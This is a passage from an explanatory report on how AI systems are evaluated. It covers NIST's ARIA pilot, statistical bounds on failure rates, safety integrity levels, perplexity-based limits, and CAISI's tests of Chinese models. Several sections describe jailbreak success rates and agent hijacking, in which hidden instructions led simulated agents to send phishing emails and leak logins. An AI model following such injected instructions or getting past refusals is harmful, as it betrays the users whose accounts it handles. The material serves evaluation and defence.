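ARIA, the programme whose pilot tested a meal planner, a travel adviser and a television guide, takes a broader approach. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels of testing:

- Model testing checks whether the application can do what its developer claims. In the pilot, testers sent it a short script of prompts, such as a request for a barbecue menu that allowed for a nut allergy.
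- Red-teaming checks whether people can make the application break its rules, such as the television guide's rule against spoilers.
- Field testing looks at regular use. People planned a meal or a trip of their own, chatted for as long as they liked and then filled in a questionnaire.

The tasks were harmless substitutes for more serious ones. A plot spoiler represented private or dangerous information, and a recipe that ignored someone's diet represented the risks of personalised AI, such as harmful bias. The public could therefore take part safely, but keeping a secret about a television series may not be much like withholding instructions for a weapon.

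Seven annotators assessed 508 conversations, and NIST combined their judgements with the testers' answers into scores from 0 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk. These are the pilot report's example scores for validity and reliability:

| Application | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel adviser | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

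NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other, because each did a different task. Within an application, results differed considerably between levels. The television guide did better on the script than with ordinary users, while the meal planner did far worse. Anyone who ran only the scripted test would have overrated the television guide and perhaps underrated the meal planner. The scripts were very short, with only three prompts for the television guide, so longer ones might have come closer to the field results.

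Users did not always agree with the expert annotators either. In field testing, annotators gave the television guide a risk score of 3.58, while its users gave it 5.00. Annotators scored the travel adviser higher than its users did, at 3.06 against 1.67. Annotators also could not always tell whether an application had broken its rules. In one round, they decided that it had in 185 cases and that it had not in 445, and could not tell in another 111.

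Because this kind of testing takes so much time, a hospital might reasonably run an automated benchmark after each model update and save field tests for major changes. In September 2026 NIST published a planning manual that sets out the elements an ARIA-style evaluation needs.

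## How rare a failure can tests rule out, and where should a limit be set?

The hospital's chatbot missed three of 200 test emergencies. Even if it had missed none, the hospital could not have concluded that it would never miss one. A test with no failures does put an upper limit on how often a system fails, but showing that a serious failure is very rare soon takes an impractical number of trials. Someone also has to decide what failure rate is acceptable.

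### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a proportion p of all requests, and testers send it n requests drawn at random. If the requests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers want to know how large p could be before a clean result would be surprising. By convention, they set that chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The result is a 95% upper bound, because if the true failure rate were higher, more than 95% of tests of that size would find at least one failure.

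| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 150,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001%, or one in a million | 10 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the test cannot show that. A chatbot that answered all 200 of the hospital's questions correctly could still miss emergencies as often as the one that got three wrong.

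Three million trials are feasible if a program marks the answers. A chemist who needed five minutes for each one would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 working years. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ n, so the testers would need 4.7 million trials to support the same claim.

### Why the bound is too hopeful for AI

The formula assumes that the test requests are independent and resemble real ones, that the grader makes no mistakes, and that the system does not change after testing. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) examines these assumptions by comparing a language model with the software in industrial safety systems.

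Attackers do not send requests at random. If 0.3% of attempts to get around a safeguard succeed, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and a program can make that many in an afternoon. The attacker can then reuse the successful wording or publish it. Zhao's method does not cover attackers and requires a separate security argument for them.

Test requests are often not independent. Suppose testers write 50 questions and reword each one 20 times to get 1,000 trials. If the model handles all 20 versions of a question alike, the test contains only 50 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 6% instead of 0.3%.

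Real requests may also differ from the test in what people ask for and how often. In one evaluation that Zhao cites, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. It would get about 87% right in a service where nine requests in ten resembled the first set, and about 59% if nine in ten resembled the second. In another study, changing only the prompt format moved an older model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

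An imperfect grader weakens the result further. If it detects only half of the failures, the true bound is twice as high. When the developer changes the model, its instructions or its filters, the old trials no longer apply to the system in use, so the developer must repeat them or explain why the change doesn't matter.

Testers can sometimes do better than the rule of three by concentrating on the requests most likely to go wrong. Suppose 1% of requests to a chatbot concern emergencies, and only those can cause serious harm. Then 30,000 emergency trials without a failure would show a failure rate below one in 10,000 for those requests and below one in a million overall. But this depends on the other 99% being harmless.

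Counting the faults a red team finds doesn't measure how often a system will fail. Zhao cites a study of nine IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Fixing 100 of those would prevent one failure every 50 years, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many. This is a good reason to fix common faults first when the concern is ordinary users, but an attacker may look for the rare ones.

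Tests can settle more modest claims. Zhao imagines a customer service chatbot whose operator will accept it only if the 95% upper bound on its rate of serious failures in conversations about billing disputes is below 2.5%. If the assumptions hold, about 120 randomly chosen conversations without a serious failure would be enough.

### Safety integrity levels

Engineers who build protective equipment for factories need much lower failure rates than that, and they specify them using IEC 61508, a standard first published in 1998. It covers electronic and programmable safety systems, such as a device that stops a press when a worker's hand breaks a beam of light. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For systems that operate continuously or frequently, each level specifies a range of dangerous failures per hour.

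| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free running needed to show the upper figure by testing alone |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

The last column applies the rule of three to hours instead of requests. Even if testers ran 1,000 identical devices at once, they would need 34 years to show that the devices met SIL 4.

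To choose a level, engineers start from the risk people will tolerate. According to IEC text reproduced in Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, the rate of dangerous failures in this mode is equivalent to the rate of hazardous events, so it must be low enough to keep the risk tolerable. If a regulator will tolerate one crushed hand in 500 years of running the press, the device can have at most about 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, which is SIL 2.

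Checking this by testing alone would mean running a press for centuries. Lundteigen's *Functional Safety* (2026), a Norwegian university text, describes how engineers instead calculate a system's reliability, build in enough spare hardware to survive a fault, and keep collecting failure data once the system is in use. Design faults are harder to include in the calculation, so for software the standard sets requirements for the development process, programming methods and tools. Even a SIL therefore depends partly on good practice, not only on a measured rate.

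The method works for the press because its safety device only has to stop the machine. Everyone can agree that failing to stop is dangerous and that a stationary press is safe. The parts have failure records, and the design seldom changes. A language model has thousands of uses, and nobody can list all its dangerous failures. Refusing to answer is not always safe, for instance when a patient asks about chest pain. Adding a second copy of the model as a backup would not help much, because a request that causes one copy to fail will probably cause the other to fail too.

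Careful development cannot make up for the limits of testing. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that techniques like those in IEC 61508 are not enough for machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn.

Engineers had similar doubts about ordinary software when programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s. Lundteigen recounts that many preferred relays because software was harder to understand and easier to alter, and its faults could stay hidden for years. Industry eventually agreed on how to use it safely. But those engineers could write down exactly what the program was supposed to do, which is much harder for a chatbot. For now, SILs are more useful for conventional equipment around a model, such as a drug pump that cannot exceed a set dose regardless of the software's instructions.

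*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, suggests that the levels AI developers have set for themselves, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels, may be a counterpart to SILs. It also notes long-standing reservations about SILs. The resemblance is limited because a SIL limits how often a protective system may fail, while a capability level describes what a model can do.

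### Limits on computing power, capability and risk

Governments and companies have proposed several kinds of limit for AI, but none specifies a tolerable failure rate as a SIL does.

| Limit | What it measures | Who sets it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used to train the model | The US president in 2023; EU lawmakers | Better methods produce the same abilities with less computing |
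| Capability threshold | What the model can do in tests | Mostly the developer | Tests miss an ability, or the developer words the threshold vaguely |
| Explicit risk level | The probability and severity of harm | A few developers, in part | Nobody has good data on rare disasters |
| Classified cyber benchmark | Advanced hacking ability | The director of the NSA | Outsiders cannot check it, and it leaves out other dangers |
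| Perplexity | How well the model predicts text | Nobody yet; OpenAI wants developers to agree on a limit | Later training adds abilities without changing the score |

Biden's 2023 order required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold meant to apply until the Commerce Department defined better criteria. The requirement ended when Trump revoked the order. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can argue otherwise.

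A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (words or parts of words), then by six. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, above the European figure and below the American one. Developers can calculate this number before training starts, and regulators can apply the same rule to every company.

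But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and it becomes less reliable as methods improve. In comments collected in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a METR researcher writes that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing more efficiently. If a new method halves the computing a model needs, a model that would have taken 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations falls below the American limit with the same abilities.

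Capability thresholds are tied more directly to the danger. A developer might decide, for example, to add safeguards once a model can give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. The developer then has to define "substantial" and find a test for it. In its first draft on misuse, NIST asked companies to put such thresholds in writing, but it dropped the request from the second.

Companies seldom explain how much risk their thresholds are meant to allow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every developer below 10% for defining its risk tolerance, except Meta (22%), OpenAI (16%) and xAI (13%). Google DeepMind linked its capability levels to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase. xAI gave figures (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism) but set no tolerance for losing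 control of a model.

xAI's figures describe how bad an event would be, not how likely it may become. A complete risk limit would need both, for instance a chance below one in 10,000 per year that a model contributes to an attack killing more than 100 people. Developers usually rely on measurable stand-ins such as test scores. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025) calls quantitative risk assessment for AI an open area of research that could reduce the need for large safety margins.

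For cyberattacks, the US government has a secret limit. Under White House Order 14409, the NSA director sets it as a threshold on a classified benchmark. The order provides for developers to ask the government whether a model still under development has reached that threshold. Outside researchers cannot check whether the benchmark predicts real attacks or whether officials apply the threshold consistently.

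### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, the model learns to predict the next token in a text. Perplexity shows how well it predicts text that developers have kept out of its training data:

log-perplexity = −(1 ÷ N) × Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

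perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

N is the number of tokens, and p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gave to the correct token, tᵢ, given the tokens before it. Lower scores are better. If the model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity would be about 0.69 and its perplexity 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

OpenAI measures this mainly on its internal code. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The company saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics in models below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began solving major open problems. Pachocki expects more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

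Pachocki argues that perplexity stays informative while benchmarks go out of date. AI could produce rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and Pachocki doubts that methods of monitoring models will keep up. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on what they must achieve before anyone passes it. One possible condition is a successor to today's tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning.

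OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in a statement on 30 November, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They want the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can monitor the model.

Perplexity has a serious gap as a measure, which Pachocki acknowledges, because training a model to reason step by step makes it much more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, so a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of the company's progress in that time. A developer close to the limit could also stop pretraining and use its remaining computing power to teach the model to reason.

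Comparing companies' models is difficult too, because companies divide text into tokens differently. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, by Taylor and McCoy, tries to correct for this. Suppose two models each give the word "unbelievable" a total probability of one in 16. If one model splits the word into two tokens and the other into four, their perplexities on it are 4 and 2, although they predicted it equally well. Dividing the log probability by the number of bytes instead of tokens removes this difference.

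Microsoft avoided the problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's private text, divided the same way, and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819. Other companies would need similar access or a new shared test set, and would have to keep the text out of their training data.

A METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz nevertheless considers perplexity a much better basis for limits than computing power alone, because it reflects gains in efficiency. That seems right for pretraining. But the plan has no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The plan also does not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), which cites Reuters.

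### A laboratory trial of uplift

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested in a real laboratory how much models help a person do something dangerous, which perplexity scores and benchmark results don't show. The study used NIST's public source of random numbers to randomly assign 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had only the internet.

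The participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They were given goals but had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves. The main measure was how many completed three tasks that together model the production of a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA and making a harmless laboratory virus. The investigators judging the results did not know which group a sample came from.

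Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three tasks. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a risk ratio of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore found no significant uplift, but its results are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

The interval is so wide because few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. If a developer set its limit at a doubling of novices' chances of success, this trial could not show whether the models had exceeded it. Even if both groups had succeeded at the same rate of 6.6%, the trial would have needed roughly 230 people in each group to rule out a doubling.

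Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Still, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

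Uplift is larger when the work takes place on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. Practical skill, which is hard to learn from text, may explain part of the difference between the studies. Hong and colleagues also found that the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, and beginners may have struggled to notice these errors.

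The laboratory result applies to the models of summer 2025, and participants had the newest of these for only the last few days of the trial. Later models are considerably stronger. By May 2026 the best scored 55% to 61% on a test of practical virology problems on which human experts averaged 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. People have also had more practice using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst a frontier model could do. The trial also left out buying the materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. The trial's design remains useful, but a regulator cannot rely on its figures for a model released in late 2026.

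### How large is the risk, and how much is acceptable?

Suppose that a certain kind of attack would succeed once a century without AI, and that a model multiplies attackers' chances by 1.4. The model then adds 0.4 successful attacks a century. A larger trial with current models could help to establish whether 1.4 is the right figure. More data would also inform the decision about whether the model's benefits to medicine or business justify the extra attacks, but that decision is political, and people who agreed on every number could still disagree about it.

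A standards body is well placed to help with the empirical question by standardising the test procedure, defining what counts as a failure, and requiring testers to report an upper bound on the failure rate instead of a bare score. It can also define a series of levels, as IEC 61508 does, so that a law or contract can specify one. Lundteigen writes that authorities, companies or society set the criteria for how much harm is tolerable, depending on the industry. The IEC standard does not set them.

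Even the technical part involves some judgement about consequences. The 95% confidence level in the rule of three is a convention. At 99%, showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about 4.6 million trials without a failure, instead of three million. Whether the extra assurance justifies the extra trials depends on how bad a failure would be. A committee can recommend a confidence level and explain its reasons, but it has no special authority to decide how much danger the public should accept.

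AI companies and a few officials now make most of these decisions. In their November statement for OpenAI, Altman and Brockman wrote that society must determine how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but they did not propose a way for society to decide.

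## What has the institute found when it tested models?

The institute has tested both American and Chinese models, but nearly all its detailed public reports are about Chinese ones. Their developers publish the weights, so the institute can download the models and run them on its own servers. To test an American model before release, it needs the developer's agreement.

### What the testing agreements provide

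OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with the institute in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in 2026. All the agreements are voluntary. NIST told its advisory committee that they give the institute "privileged access" to models before and after release. In return, developers receive the test results in confidence and can use them to improve their safeguards.

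Testers can also get versions of a model that customers cannot. For the capability tests in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the institute ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and two Anthropic models with their system-level safeguards, which are protections around a model such as filters, switched off. With the filters on, a model that could break into a computer might appear unable to because a filter blocked the attempt.

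The public sees only what the institute or the developer decides to publish. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published reports on their joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both models are now long out of date. Since then, American models have appeared in the institute's published assessments mainly as comparisons for Chinese ones.

### Safety, ability and competition

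The institute published its first assessment of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. It tested three models from DeepSeek against four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* says that DeepSeek lagged in "performance, cost, security and adoption", of which only security is direct evidence about safety.

The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best. One American model also cost 35% less on average for similar performance. These results matter to companies choosing a supplier and governments watching a rival, but a cheaper or more capable model is not necessarily safer. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, which means a flaw could affect more people but doesn't show that the models have one.

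Cyber ability is harder to classify, because a model that is good at attacking computers is both a stronger product and a greater danger, especially if anyone can download it. It can also help defenders.

In December 2025 CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model scored 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. On one mathematics benchmark it beat GPT-5 by 93.1% to 91.8%. The institute judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though few people had adopted it. In its first month it had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had in the same period.

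### How many months behind?

On 1 May 2026 the institute reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the American frontier by about eight months. These are some of the scores that CAISI (2026) gave for V4 and three American models:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimated from part of the test) |
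| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% |
| School mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Overall ability score | 1,260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

The overall score comes from item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. The log odds that a model succeeds at a task equal the model's ability minus the task's difficulty, as in the simple mixed model for benchmark results.

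The institute finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts ability to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4, so its odds of solving any task are about 14 times V4's. If V4 had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

To convert points into months, the institute plots the scores against the models' release dates. It fits one straight line through the American frontier models, meaning those that beat every earlier American model, and another through the Chinese ones. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines. Suppose the American line rises by 50 points a month and a new Chinese model scores 400 points below it. The American line was at that level eight months earlier, so the model is eight months behind. If the American line rose by 80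 points a month, the same 400-point gap would be a lag of five months.

The lag also averages over five fields, which the institute weights equally: cyber, software, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4's results varied between skills. It beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks but scored 16 points lower on PortBench. Someone worried mainly about cyberattacks would weight the fields differently and get a different lag. The V4 comparison covers only publicly released models, so it cannot show how far V4 was behind the best models inside American companies.

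According to DeepSeek's own results, V4 was level with American models that were only two months old. The institute replies that it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones V4 did badly on. Two of the nine benchmarks were not public, so their questions are less likely to have been in V4's training data.

Other estimates use different tests. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 with closed models on cyber tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from the research group Epoch AI to place GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

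| Model | Estimate by | Subject | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | The institute | Overall | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | The institute | Overall | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | The institute | Cyber | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

For GLM-5.2, the institute's figures in the table are the time between its release in June 2026 and the release of the American model it matched. It matched GPT-5.2 overall and Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. The methods used for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 differ, so the table does not show that the cyber gap widened between them. UK AISI's series suggests that the gap had been narrowing from a range of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

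### How dangerous are the cyber abilities?

A model's ability to attack computer networks matters more for safety than how it ranks against other models. The institute and UK AISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, in the days before its planned open-weight release. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

One test, ExploitBench, measures how powerful an attack a model can build from each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious outcome is running code of the model's choice on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the most capable models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

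In a second test, the model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models tested earlier completed it in six and seven of ten.

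Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, which shows that it can sometimes do this, but ten attempts are too few to show how often. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate is from below 1% to about 45%. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that the model can attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself if someone directs it and gives it a way into the network. They add that the simulated network has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route that its designers deliberately left open.

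A model's ExploitBench score can also vary between reports. The institute's report on GLM-5.2 gave the model 21.4%, but a report completed two weeks later gave it 24%. Neither report explains the difference. It is too small to change the ranking, but it would matter if a standard set a limit at 23%.

The institute published an assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber abilities on 17 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, quote its finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. In their own simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, so an independent repeat of that comparison would be stronger evidence.

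### Do the safeguards work?

The institute's safeguard tests measure how often a model responds to requests it should refuse. In the 2025 assessment, testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get around refusals. The most secure DeepSeek model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These results are much better evidence about safety than the scores for mathematics or cost, although a response may not be useful.

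GLM-5.2 did better in 2026, at least on requests that state a malicious purpose. The institute gave the model 30 such cyber requests, with and without jailbreaks, and it refused most of them. When it did respond to a jailbreak, its answers often contained less relevant detail than before. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working exploit without an openly malicious purpose. It seems to have learned in training to react to how a request is worded, so its refusals would stop only attackers who state their purpose.

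GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. The biology test does not check whether answers are correct, so a wrong answer full of technical detail counts against a model as much as a correct one. The test also cannot measure how much either answer would help someone.

Thirty requests is a small sample. By the rule of three, even a model that refused all 30 could comply with almost 10% of similar requests. The institute also tested the American models with the safeguards that the public gets, including filters, but tested the Chinese models without added filters, which it says is how they would run if users hosted them themselves. Z.ai's own online service might give different results.

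The institute treats these results as a lower bound on how easily downloadable models can be misused. Users who run a model on their own computers can alter it so that it stops refusing requests, so a high refusal rate offers little protection against a determined attacker. The rate is still useful to a company that plans to offer the model to ordinary customers.

### Can an attacker take over an agent?

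In a jailbreak the user wants the model to misbehave, but in agent hijacking the user is the victim of instructions that somebody else has hidden. To test this, the institute built a simulated office system and had language models fill it with thousands of realistic emails, calendar entries and documents. An agent gets an ordinary job to do there, and testers record whether it carries out the attacker's task instead:

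Attack success rate = attacked runs in which the agent is hijacked ÷ all attacked runs

In the institute's 2025 tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away login details in the simulation. The ratio alone does not show how often agents followed the instructions, since it would fit rates of 12% and 1% as well as 60% and 5%.

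The institute tried 31 publicly known attacks against GLM-5.2, with four attacker tasks and three places to hide the instructions. For each of the 12 combinations, it chose the attack that worked best in trial runs and tested it in fresh scenarios, where the success rate was zero.

Real attackers can go beyond published attacks, so the institute has a program that invents attacks, tests them on a particular model and develops the most successful ones further. GLM-5.2 resisted the attacks for more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. Its perfect score against known attacks had overstated its security, which NIST says security benchmarks often do.

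The program measures how much effort a takeover requires, which is more informative than a pass mark against a fixed list of attacks. The evidence of this kind published so far for GLM-5.2 covers only five runs on one attacker task and one hiding place. Repeated attempts also matter, because an attack that works one time in ten has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

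These results matter for the safety of anyone who gives an agent access to email or accounts, though granting an agent only the permissions it needs can limit what it can do if hijacked.

### DualChem

The institute's newest public benchmark, DualChem, covers chemistry questions whose answers have both good and bad uses. Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services to AI developers and governments, released it on 28 October 2026. It was the first benchmark from a research agreement that Scale AI and the institute signed in February 2025. The government chose the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Government experts helped decide the benchmark's scope and question categories.

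Chemists wrote the 600 questions, and reviewers with doctorates checked them. The questions cover work such as designing molecules and purifying substances. None is openly malicious, and a student with a failed experiment might ask the same question as someone making a poison.

*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that more than 30 models answered an average of about 50% of the questions correctly, and that the best answered about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry got about 32% right alone and 48% with a model's help. That is a substantial gain on written questions, but these people were not novices, and the results do not show whether they could have carried out the procedures in a laboratory.

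The models often flagged a possible harmful use of a question but answered it anyway. This is not always a failure, because the benchmark consists of questions with legitimate uses, and a model that refused every question it flagged would be useless to the student. More worryingly, refusals hardly depended on the balance of risk and benefit. Sehwag told FedScoop that the researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find that pattern.

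The models' ratings of the risk's severity also matched the experts' ratings only weakly. This counts less against the models if the experts disagreed with each other too.

DualChem's accuracy scores measure a model's knowledge of chemistry. The relation between what the model flags as risky and what it refuses shows whether its refusals reflect its own assessment of risk. A regulator should consider these results separately, because a developer could improve the link between flagging and refusing without making the model worse at chemistry.

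Scale has kept the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. It hopes to build similar tests for the government in other fields, so it has a commercial interest in DualChem's success.

### Are the comparisons fair?

The choice of comparison model can change the main result of a cost evaluation. To compare costs with V4, the institute excluded American models that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The rule is defensible because it compares V4 with its closest American competitor on price, but V4 would probably have looked even cheaper against a typical American model of similar ability.

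The safeguard comparisons have a different weakness. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, all the Chinese models are open-weight and all the American ones are closed, so a gap between the groups could come from the developers' countries, from whether the weights are open, or from the filters that only the American models had. Adding an American open-weight model would help separate these explanations.

The institute also tests whether models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The institute says the AI Action Plan directs it to do this work. The results are useful to people who rely on a chatbot for news about China, but they concern political influence and the accuracy of information, not whether a model would help with a weapon. The test also covers only one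 government's talking points, so it cannot show whether a model repeats those of other governments.

Outsiders cannot check some of the institute's results because the tasks are private. The institute keeps them private to prevent contamination, in which a model trains on material related to a test, and its own scores give some support to this concern. V4 was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-bench Verified and 16 points behind on the private PortBench. Contamination of the public test could explain the difference, though PortBench may also be harder or test a different skill. The institute has promised to publish a detailed description of PortBench. It could do the same for its other private tests without releasing the questions.

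The imbalance between countries is the hardest to justify on safety grounds, because far more Americans probably use American models than Chinese ones. The institute does have reasons for it, since the Action Plan calls for public evaluations of Chinese models, while the agreements with American developers promise them confidential results. Even after officials told the institute in June to stop publishing assessments, it released at least three, all of Chinese models (GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3).

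These reports include some results for American models. The GLM-5.2 assessment gives ExploitBench scores of 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 40.7% for GPT-5.5, and compares GLM-5.2's refusals with those of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. But it does not examine the American models' weaknesses in the same detail. An American hospital choosing between Claude and ChatGPT would learn more from these reports about the risks of a Chinese model than about the risks of either product.

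## What gives a voluntary standard force, and who checks that it is met?

NIST cannot make a developer follow its advice, and the institute cannot test an unreleased American model unless the developer agrees. But a voluntary document can gain force if a legislature rewards companies that follow it, a buyer writes it into a contract, or a court treats it as evidence of what a careful company would have done. In the EU, a company that follows a cited standard is presumed to comply with the law.

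### State laws that rely on standards

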